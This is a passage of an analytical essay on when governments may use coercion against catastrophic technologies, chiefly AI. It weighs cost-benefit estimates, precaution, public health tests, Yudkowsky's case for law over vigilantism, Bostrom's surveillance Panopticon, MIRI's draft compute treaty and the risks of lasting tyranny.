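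Shulman and Thornley give a more recent version in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war), they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

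They then list protective measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, including better vaccines, early detection of new pathogens and research on AI safety. They assume the package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, which would still save 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies already value saving a life based on what people will pay to avoid small risks and how much extra they demand for dangerous jobs. With a low figure of $7 million a life and a high discount rate for future benefits, the package is worth $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

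The weakest part of the calculation is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by arguing that it is easy to reach. If the figure were a quarter as large, the package would fail their cautious version of the test but, with everything else unchanged, still pass the less cautious one.

None of these measures forces a company to stop a project, so the argument supports coercion only if spending is not enough. It may even weaken the present case for a ban, because a government that has not yet bought cheap protection can hardly claim to have run out of alternatives.

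The same method could easily justify harsh measures, though. If someone has a 1% chance of destroying a city of a million people, locking that person up prevents 10,000 expected deaths and takes away one person's freedom. The same calculation would justify locking up everyone under that much suspicion, although about 99 in every hundred of them would be innocent. Most of us think innocent people have a claim against such treatment that isn't overridden simply because more people would benefit, and rights theorists have been trying to explain why.

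### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Huemer gets much larger numbers because he counts future people. By his count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. That is 12,500 times the expected loss if only people alive today are counted, which is 8,000 lives.

Many people distrust the larger figure. Shulman and Thornley object that the reasoning behind it "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people now for minuscule reductions in risk. They might have to cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation. They might also slow dangerous research by paying scientists large salaries to do something else, which would not be coercive. Voters would not tolerate such a programme for long, and Shulman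 and Thornley see moral as well as practical objections to imposing it on them.

One of Huemer's readers wrote that once we count the distant future, the consequences become so large that they outweigh any right limiting what we may do to people, unless creating more happy people does not make the world better. Someone who accepted Huemer's sum without limit could justify almost any cruelty that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million.

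Nobody can reliably measure a probability as small as one in a million. If a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, the result is a poor guide to the real danger. The scientists who predicted the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test were confident, but they greatly underestimated it. It is also hard to know whether a policy would reduce such a small risk or increase it. A ban on some kind of research might have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and an equal chance of causing it by delaying a discovery that humanity will need. Bostrom made fun of reasoning from tiny probabilities in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a short dialogue in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically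 large reward.

Huemer argues against ignoring small risks altogether. He expects that whatever eventually destroys humanity will have looked improbable in advance, and that by the time it looks imminent nobody will be able to stop it. This is a good reason to investigate dangers early, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of many improbable dangers deserve a ban.

Estimates of the risks that people now argue about most are far above one in a million. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Someone who completely rejects Huemer's arithmetic could still find that estimate alarming.

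### Can a ban be the reckless choice?

The precautionary principle holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has long criticised its stronger forms because bans and regulations create risks of their own. A principle that forbids every serious risk would forbid both a dangerous technology and the ban on it. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he defends a narrower principle, under which governments facing a possible catastrophe should give special attention to avoiding the worst outcome, particularly if nobody can say how probable it is. But they must still consider what the precaution would cost and what new dangers it would create.

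Suppose a ban on some research removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, preventing 800,000 expected deaths. If the ban also delays by ten years a treatment that would save 100,000 people a year, the delay leads to a million deaths. A person who cares only about the expected number of deaths among people alive today should oppose the ban. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than an equal number of separate deaths may still support it, and so may anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations. If the ban might also leave the world without a vaccine in some future pandemic, then both banning and allowing the research could lead to catastrophe, and a rule to avoid the worst outcome no longer gives a clear answer.

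### Five tests from public health

Doctors and health officials have long had to decide when to restrict people who have done nothing wrong, since a person with an infectious disease may be dangerous to others. In 2002 James Childress and other specialists in public health ethics proposed five conditions that a measure should meet before it overrides people's liberty. The table applies them to a government's plan to suspend experiments that make viruses more contagious.

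| Test | What the government must ask | What could fail the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Will it probably reduce the danger? | The same experiments move abroad |
| Necessity | Could something less coercive achieve as much? | Safer laboratories would be enough |
| Least restriction | Is this the mildest version that would work? | It covers all virology, including harmless work |
| Proportionality | Do the benefits outweigh the burdens? | The danger is slight and the research would save many lives |
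| Public justification | Can officials explain their reasons to the people affected? | They refuse to explain, or give a false reason |

Proportionality is the only test that depends heavily on the probability of a catastrophe, so people who disagree completely about that probability can often still agree that a measure fails one of the other tests. Florida's geoengineering law, for instance, is not the least restrictive option, because it also bans cloud seeding. Public justification can be especially difficult with dangerous knowledge. In the *Progressive* case, the government relied on secret court filings because a full public explanation would have revealed what it was trying to hide.

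The necessity test is complicated because a government can create the necessity itself. New York City had a tuberculosis epidemic in the late 1980s. Richard Coker's *From Chaos to Coercion* (2000) describes how the authorities had neglected the treatable disease for years, partly to save money, and then turned to detaining patients and supervising their medication. Milder measures might have been too slow by then.

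Such a government may still act, because the people who would suffer from its inaction were not the ones who neglected the disease. But voters can hold officials responsible for the coercion that earlier action would have avoided. Anyone who dislikes raiding laboratories therefore has a good reason to support screening, inspections and better ventilation while there is still time for them to work.

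### When experts disagree a thousandfold

A disagreement about probability matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose a one-year ban would cost Americans $100 billion, and the project it stops might kill everyone. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of saving a life was $11.8 million in 2021, so the deaths of all 330 million Americans would count as a loss of about $3.9 quadrillion. The ban is worth its cost if it removes a risk greater than

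$100 billion / $3.9 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 39,000

If the experts' estimates range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision, because every estimate is above the threshold. Disagreement can matter if one expert says 1 in 10 and another, equally credible, says 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average of the two is about 5%, almost all of it from the higher estimate, while averaging the orders of magnitude gives 1 in 1,000. If the ban works, it passes on either average. But if most of the research would continue abroad, and the ban would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1 in 390 and the ban passes only on the ordinary average.

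Ordinary averaging therefore has a weakness like the unilateralist's curse. If nine experts say one in a million and a tenth says 10%, the average is about 1%, almost all of it due to the tenth expert. That expert could be right, so officials can't just discard the highest number. They have to examine the reasons behind it and how accurate such experts' past predictions were. The record so far is reason for caution. Shulman and Thornley mention that machine learning researchers gave implausibly different answers in an earlier survey when the questions changed slightly, and that AI performance in June 2022 fell outside forecasters' 90% range on two of four benchmarks, less than a year after the forecasts.

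### Who has to prove what?

It seems fairer to divide the burden of proof between the state and the developer than to place it all on either one. The state usually can't prove that a project will cause a catastrophe until the catastrophe has happened, and no important new technology could pass if its developer had to prove that it won't cause one. Officials should first have to describe a credible way in which the project could cause a catastrophe, and give evidence that independent experts can check. The developer, who knows most about the project and expects to profit from it, should then have to show what would prevent that.

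The amount of evidence officials need should also depend on what they want to do. A demand for safety test results does little damage if the suspicion is wrong, so a plausible suspicion should be enough. A six-month suspension needs better evidence, though officials can lift it if they are wrong. Prison sentences should require much stronger evidence, because nobody can give a person back the years. A government would still have to judge probabilities, but it could take some measures before the whole scientific dispute is settled.

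A temporary ban may last for years if officials keep saying they need more evidence and the ban prevents anyone from collecting it. A fixed end date would help, as would allowing small, supervised experiments.

### A duty to protect life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists do not agree on how large that risk is. They derive this duty from the right to life and the precautionary principle together. They interpret the right to life in international human rights law as requiring states to take active steps against threats to life, and they regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law.

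Courts have accepted part of this reasoning for ordinary hazards. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people who lived beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier, and in 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. However, the danger at the tip was well understood, while experts still dispute whether AI could cause extinction.

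Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the legal meaning of the precautionary principle, so a court might well reject their conclusion. Even if a court agreed, the duty would not determine which measure a government must take. A state might meet it by requiring tests and licences, without banning anything. The right to life also protects people from the state, so it cannot permit officials to use unlimited force.

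### Who may use force?

Philosophers have usually wanted to deny private individuals the power to coerce others, which might explain why only the state may stop a project that threatens everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas thought this power should belong to the whole people or to a public official, and Kant argued that without a state no judge has the authority to settle disputes about rights. Kant also thought force could be rightful when it removes an obstacle to other people's freedom. That could justify stopping a dangerous project, but it leaves open who should decide that the project is dangerous.

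Yudkowsky's April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gives a more practical reason for leaving force to the state. He argues that force in a well-run state is predictable and avoidable. People know they won't be shot if they pay their taxes. Even if a law is unjust, such as one that takes two-thirds of a peasant's harvest, people who can learn the rules can at least avoid the violence. He wants a ban on superintelligence to work the same way. AI executives would know exactly what they must not build, and would have nothing to fear from the police if they didn't build it.

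Yudkowsky wrote the essay after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He condemns the attack and argues that such violence could not prevent extinction, since other people and companies would carry on the work. He adds that it frightens the public and damages the cause it is meant to help, and he cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often. One reader doubted the statistics, because movements that succeed through violence tend to hide or excuse it afterwards. Another, who had reviewed the research on protests, was about 80% confident that violent ones do not work.

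The unilateralist's curse is a better reason to reject violence by individuals than the claim that violence doesn't work, because somebody may one day believe they have found a case where it would. Suppose a thousand people are worried about a technology, and each has a 0.5% chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would save the world. If they all decide alone, the chance that at least one of them attacks is over 99%. The attacker will usually be whoever has most overestimated the danger or the benefits of violence, and the victims will have had no hearing and no chance to appeal. A court can make the same mistake, but it has to hear the other side first, and a higher court can reverse its decision.

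Yudkowsky wants the great powers to warn every country that they will destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails, even one in nuclear-armed North Korea. He thinks a clear warning would make a strike less likely to be needed. But a warning would not necessarily make the strike lawful. The United Nations Charter generally forbids one country to attack another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, and North Korea would not have consented to the ban if it had refused to sign the treaty. A strike that risked nuclear war would also need a very strong case to pass the proportionality test.

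The first commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepts that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denies that states always punish predictably and that private groups are always vigilantes. The commenter cites the English Parliament, which fought Charles I in the name of rules that the Crown was breaking. Modern states can also be capricious, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, saying that his description fits an ideal state and "not all actual countries".

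The objection means that a government does not make a ban legitimate just by issuing it. The companies must be able to find out in advance what the law forbids, the law must apply to the president's friends as well as to their rivals, and a court must be able to overrule the officials who enforce it. The objection does not justify the attack on Altman's house, which followed no rule that anyone could have learned and obeyed.

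## How much surveillance and control would enforcement take?

Even a ban with clear rules and independent courts needs officials who can find the people breaking it. How many people they have to watch depends mainly on whether the technology has a chokepoint. If a dangerous device needs a part that only a few factories can make, officials can monitor those factories, but if anyone can build it from things found in most kitchens, they may have to monitor people's homes.

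### When everyone has the ingredients

Bostrom sketches one possible way to watch for people making destructive technology at home. He calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and cars. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both people and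 machines check the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He assumes the $140 figure, expecting cameras, data storage and AI to keep getting cheaper. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

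Accuracy may be a bigger problem than cost. In the earlier example, there were eight billion potential attackers and about eight attempts a year. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer only once every ten years, it would still raise 800 million false alarms a year, or 100 million for each real attempt. If an officer needed five minutes to dismiss each one, handling them all would take about 33,000 full-time officers, roughly the size of New York City's police force. The whole system could miss no more than one attempt in 80,000, and it is hard to imagine officers staying that alert when the average officer would see a real attempt about once in 4,000 years.

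Bostrom thinks only some dangerous technologies would call for such close surveillance. The main case is Type 1 ("easy nukes"), especially if the materials are already widely available. Even then, the police would need time to act and some way to tell an attack from innocent behaviour. They might catch someone who needed a month to build a weapon in a garage, but probably not someone who could make one in ten minutes with kitchen equipment. Close surveillance could also help if many people were doing harm that was hard to observe, or if an invention let criminal gangs grow too strong for the state to subdue. Controlling carbon emissions wouldn't require it, and neither would controlling weapons that only states can build.

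Where the Panopticon is necessary, it has to cover every country. Bostrom argues that if one person could kill billions with a pathogen, it would be unacceptable for any state to go without such controls, even a well-run one whose constitution protects privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. Universal surveillance would therefore need a global authority, or a dominant superpower, able to impose it on governments that refused.

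### When a few factories make the key part

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, thinks specialised chips can serve as one for now. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips.

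MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use this narrow supply chain as the basis for a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Its limits apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The main provisions are:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model. A training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission.
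- Within 120 days, each country must find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are.
- Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory that they can't monitor must stop making AI chips.
- Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use show what the chips are doing. If no method gives enough assurance, the owners must switch them off.
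- Governments ban or monitor research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal.
- States check on each other with satellites, intelligence services, protected whistleblowers and up to 20 short-notice inspections per country per year.

A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use for breaking the ban, because sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. But the training limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues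 say their numbers are only best guesses.

Researchers would feel the surveillance most. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to building the best models. Officials might interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in their laboratories. This would seriously burden people who have harmed nobody, but 5,000 people are less than a millionth of the number the Panopticon would watch.

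Research would also be the hardest part to police. The draft cites the American law on nuclear secrets as a precedent, but in the *Progressive* case the government stopped trying to enforce that law after a private citizen's letter about hydrogen bomb design was published. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers might go undetected.

### Finding the chips

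Large data centres are difficult to hide because they are big and use a lot of electricity. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services could easily find one with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Enforcing their limit of 16 chips would therefore depend on sales records, company declarations and informants.

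Existing export controls show how much smuggling enforcement can miss. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If they were all in one place, those chips would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

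Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are, such as inspections, company declarations or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

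In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) complains that the act's March 2026 version calls only for "periodic" inspections, which could give owners time to prepare, and gives officials up to a year to impose the requirement. Tracking future exports would also do little to locate chips that smugglers have already moved.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. Scher and colleagues think it could take two to five years to develop chips that inspectors could reliably monitor from a distance. Until then, inspectors would have to work on site, and governments may refuse to let foreigners into military data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union did accept intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite their mutual distrust. But the draft is weak here because its short-notice inspections need the consent of every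 member of an executive council that at first consists only of the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on spies and satellites.

### Why control training and not use?

A state would find it much easier to stop somebody from training a dangerous model than to stop people from using it afterwards. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, examines how governments could lose the ability to impose a regime like the one in the draft treaty. He points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. One of the largest publicly available models takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training normally produces many copies, and nobody has found a way for a company or government to prove that it has deleted them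 all.

Models also spread quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best private ones by an average of four months. A gaming chip costing less than $2,500 can run models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, although Epoch AI warns that small models may do better on tests than in real use. If a leading model gained a dangerous ability and companies kept releasing models at this pace, hobbyists might have the same ability at home within about a year.

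The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models because, in 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that those models could do much to help create superintelligence. That judgement may already be out of date. If the employees who told Mills of their fears about unreleased models are right, a ban on training would come too late for those models, and governments would also have to guard every copy and monitor its use.

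### How quickly does a threshold wear out?

A limit on training compute gets weaker as researchers find better methods and better data. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^25 operations to train today, and the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it will take

10^25 / r^t

If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be about 4 × 10^22 operations after five years, which 16 H100s could perform in about a month. If it falls sixtyfold a year, it will be about 3 × 10^21 operations after two years, which the same chips could perform in about two days.

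| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after two years | Needed after five years | Time until 16 chips could do it in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 6 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 10^20 | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 3 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 20 months |

The sixtyfold rate can hardly last for five years. If it did, training a powerful model would take only 1.3 × 10^16 operations, which a single H100 can perform in about 13 seconds, and nobody expects training to become that fast.

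Researchers disagree widely about the real rate. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which examines models from 2023 to 2025. Averaging the same data differently gives sixteenfold, and the post forecasts about twentyfold for the next year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

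*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports rates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but warns that the method is quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives tenfold as its best guess, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. A government relying on that range could not tell whether its threshold would last ten years or less than two.

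The table may exaggerate the danger from small clusters. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggest that many gains in algorithmic efficiency appear only when developers use a lot of compute. An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold at small scales, or about 1.5-fold a year. If they are right, the compute needed might fall quickly at first and then more slowly as it approached what a small cluster can do.

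That would make enforcement easier, but the evidence is limited. The experiments used very small models and mostly left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the progress. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which sometimes takes a small fraction of the original compute. A ban that stopped the strongest models from improving would limit this shortcut too.

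The compute needed can also drop suddenly instead of falling at the average rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, roughly two years' progress at the threefold rate. Officials lowering a threshold on schedule could suddenly find it too high. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as chips.

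### Narrow rules now or broad ones later?

Without limits on research, officials would have to watch more and more people, which is the problem Toner describes. At the threefold rate, the smallest cluster they needed to watch would shrink from 16 chips to about five after a year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which would bring a policy that began with watching a few factories much closer to the Panopticon. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and are certain that it is morally undesirable.

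Barnett therefore argues that governments should act while a narrow policy can still work. He thinks it would be difficult to recover chips once they had spread widely, and almost impossible to undo a discovery or the release of a dangerous model. For now he does not ask for a halt. He wants governments to do the following:

- record where advanced chips are and require new ones to verify their location
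- encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips
- keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections
- require companies to report their models' abilities and any serious incidents
- pay for research on monitoring, and start talks between the United States and China.

Bostrom similarly argues that a surveillance system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, but a blogger might publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow, leaving governments only days or hours to respond. He suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused, though he admits that even a dormant system might make oppression more likely.

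Early rules rest on the weakest evidence. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. There are no clear "points of no return". He concludes that governments should be cautious, but the same ignorance could lead them to restrict the wrong thing. The draft treaty's limit would have prevented the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People have used that model without causing a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues would answer that the limit has to leave a margin for better methods. Even so, nobody can calculate how large that margin should be, and the public would lose useful models because of it.

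Supporters can also claim every year that the window is closing. If it hasn't closed, they can say it is about to, and if no disaster has happened, they can say the world was lucky. Governments need some way to find out whether they were wrong.

The case for acting early is much stronger for a register of chips than for a ban on research. A register would be a small burden compared with a halt, and officials could scrap it if the danger faded. It would also help a government that only wanted to catch smugglers. A research ban might last for decades under the draft, and scientists would never find out which useful discoveries it had prevented. The possibility of needing strong controls later is a good reason to start the register now, but not to start the research ban without better evidence that the danger is near.

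### What if a country refuses?

A country that stopped alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused its AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

As an incentive to join, the draft treaty lets members buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting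 and what would end the attack. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow the government.

States have used this kind of force against nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues cite these attacks as precedents, but say they show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures will succeed. A software project is also harder to disable than a uranium plant, because other countries may already have copies of the model.

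Yudkowsky first proposed conventional strikes in 2023, when he wrote in *TIME* that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He says in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that critics have misquoted him as wanting to use nuclear weapons, which he rejects. He wants the threat to be explicit because some wars have started when a leader misread a vague one. He cites the theory that Hitler took Britain's polite warnings over Poland in 1939 as a sign that it would not fight.

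He thinks North Korea has about 50 nuclear bombs, but doubts that it would answer a conventional strike with a nuclear one, because its leaders probably know that would end badly for them. He would carry out the strike despite the risk of nuclear retaliation. The obvious objection is that the strike might start the kind of catastrophe he wants to prevent.

The disagreement depends on how likely each side thinks human extinction is. As a rough calculation, suppose a strike on North Korea had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 100 million people, an expected loss of five million lives. Counting only people alive today, the strike would be justified if it removed more than a 1-in-1,600 chance of human extinction. The choice is easy for Yudkowsky, but someone who put the extinction risk at one in 100,000 would find the strike reckless. The attackers would also have to be right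 about what was in the building. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

The threat would be far less credible against a major nuclear power. If a strike on Chinese or American data centres had a 20% chance of starting a war that killed two billion people, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points to be worth the risk. Either country might be able to slow the other's project with sanctions or sabotage, but could not safely force it to stop. An enforceable ban would therefore need the support of both the Chinese and American governments.

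## Could the power to coerce be the greater danger?

If China and the United States jointly enforced a ban on a technology, hardly anybody could resist them, and an agency able to find every secret laboratory could also find the opposition's secret meetings. Critics of coercion therefore want to count its dangers as well as those of the technology. They worry about lasting tyranny, weapons that governments build for themselves, inventions that nobody will make, and officials who use their powers badly or for other purposes.

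### A dictatorship that never ends

Almost every totalitarian regime so far has fallen or softened, with a few exceptions like North Korea's. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why, and whether the pattern will continue. Hitler's regime fell because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao died in office, and their successors were less willing to rule by terror. Soviet and Chinese leaders could also see that freer countries were richer, which made some of them doubt their own system.

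Caplan thinks technology could remove the problem of succession. Better surveillance could expose disloyal officials before they rose to the top, and medicine that slowed ageing could keep a dictator in power for centuries. A world government would have no rival countries for people to compare it with or flee to.

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5%. If the number of independent countries doesn't fall, his estimate drops to 0.1%. If it falls to one, the estimate rises to 25%. These are guesses, but the last is 250 times the second. A regime like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would need both the surveillance and the global authority that worry Caplan.

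A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody, because humanity would permanently lose most of its potential. Someone who puts preventing existential catastrophe above everything else therefore can't simply conclude in favour of coercion, because the same priority counts against any measure that makes such a dictatorship more likely.

The reply is that few coercive measures would give a dictator much more power. A register of DNA orders or a licence for virus laboratories, for example, would be of little use to one. Dictators can also buy surveillance cameras and software without a policy on dangerous technology, and many already have. A catastrophe could also lead to tyranny, because a government that had just lost several cities would build its controls in a panic, with little thought for how to limit them.

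### Governments built the worst weapons

No private group has ever had a nuclear weapon, but governments had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The pattern is similar for biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or stockpile them, and then secretly expanded its programme through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax for use in war. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. By contrast, nobody died when the cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo.

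The convention had no inspectors, so it restrained only governments that meant to keep their word. The Soviet case is therefore a poor reason to reject enforcement altogether, though it is a good reason not to have one government enforce rules on everybody else.

Maxwell Tabarrok makes a broader case against a world government in his essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. He points out that states caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. He expects a world surveillance state to seek dangerous technologies, because it would need better weapons than anyone who might try to overthrow it. Bostrom himself suggests that a global authority could keep a nuclear arsenal to deter countries from breaking away.

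Governments can also do harm while sincerely trying to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call this "response risk" and argue that scholars of existential risk neglect it. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by seizing emergency powers and then keep them. Their main example is nuclear weapons. The United States gave the president alone the power to launch its missiles so that it could respond quickly to a Soviet attack. It also built a system of military secrecy that weakened democratic control and did not clearly stop the weapons from spreading.

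They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that the more emergency provisions a government used, the more people died, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. That is suggestive, but badly run governments may be worse at saving lives and also quicker to declare an emergency.

Cremer and Kemp describe mass surveillance as Bostrom's "preferred solution", which is unfair because his paper leaves open whether anyone should build such a system. Their point about how politicians might read him is better. A box of policy implications in his paper mentions real-time worldwide surveillance, and an aspiring autocrat could quote it without the caveats.

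They think scholars have dismissed outright bans and moratoriums too quickly, and they cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war as a ban that seems to have worked. They oppose coercion only when security officials design it in private. They want panels of ordinary citizens to debate coercive policies first, because those citizens would bear the risk.

Huemer is still right that a device that can destroy the world is less dangerous in a few hands than in billions. But controls that bind only private actors don't limit states' arsenals, which are the largest, and may add to them if the state takes over the projects it forbids. The controls on enriched uranium are better in this respect because international inspectors apply them to many governments as well as to companies.

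### Does slowing research make people safer?

A ban that prevents a dangerous invention may also prevent the invention that would have made it harmless. Tabarrok adds this to Bostrom's urn by supposing that every black ball has an antidote among the white ones, as a virus has a vaccine. Civilisation is then in danger only between drawing the black ball and drawing its antidote. If many people draw at once, the two balls are more likely to come out together, and if everyone draws faster, the wait between them is shorter.

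Suppose a method of making a deadly virus will arrive in 10 years and a vaccine against it in 20, and each month in between carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe before the vaccine is then about 70%. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive after 5 and 10 years, and the chance would fall to about 45%.

But the selective delay that Bostrom recommends would do better. If a government held back only the virus method for eight years, the dangerous period would shrink to two years and the chance of catastrophe to about 21%. If it also held back the vaccine for eight years, the chance would still be 70%, and the danger would only come later. The benefit of delay therefore depends largely on whether officials can tell the dangerous technology from the protective one.

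Tabarrok doubts they can. Basic research has uses nobody foresees, and even an accurate rule may stop the wrong people. His example is using lasers to enrich uranium, which could produce either reactor fuel or material for bombs. Companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey an international ban, while North Korea would probably ignore it, so the ban would mostly hold back the peaceful use. He also thinks a state that feared losing power would suppress far more than the dangerous inventions, because a society that doesn't change is easier to control.

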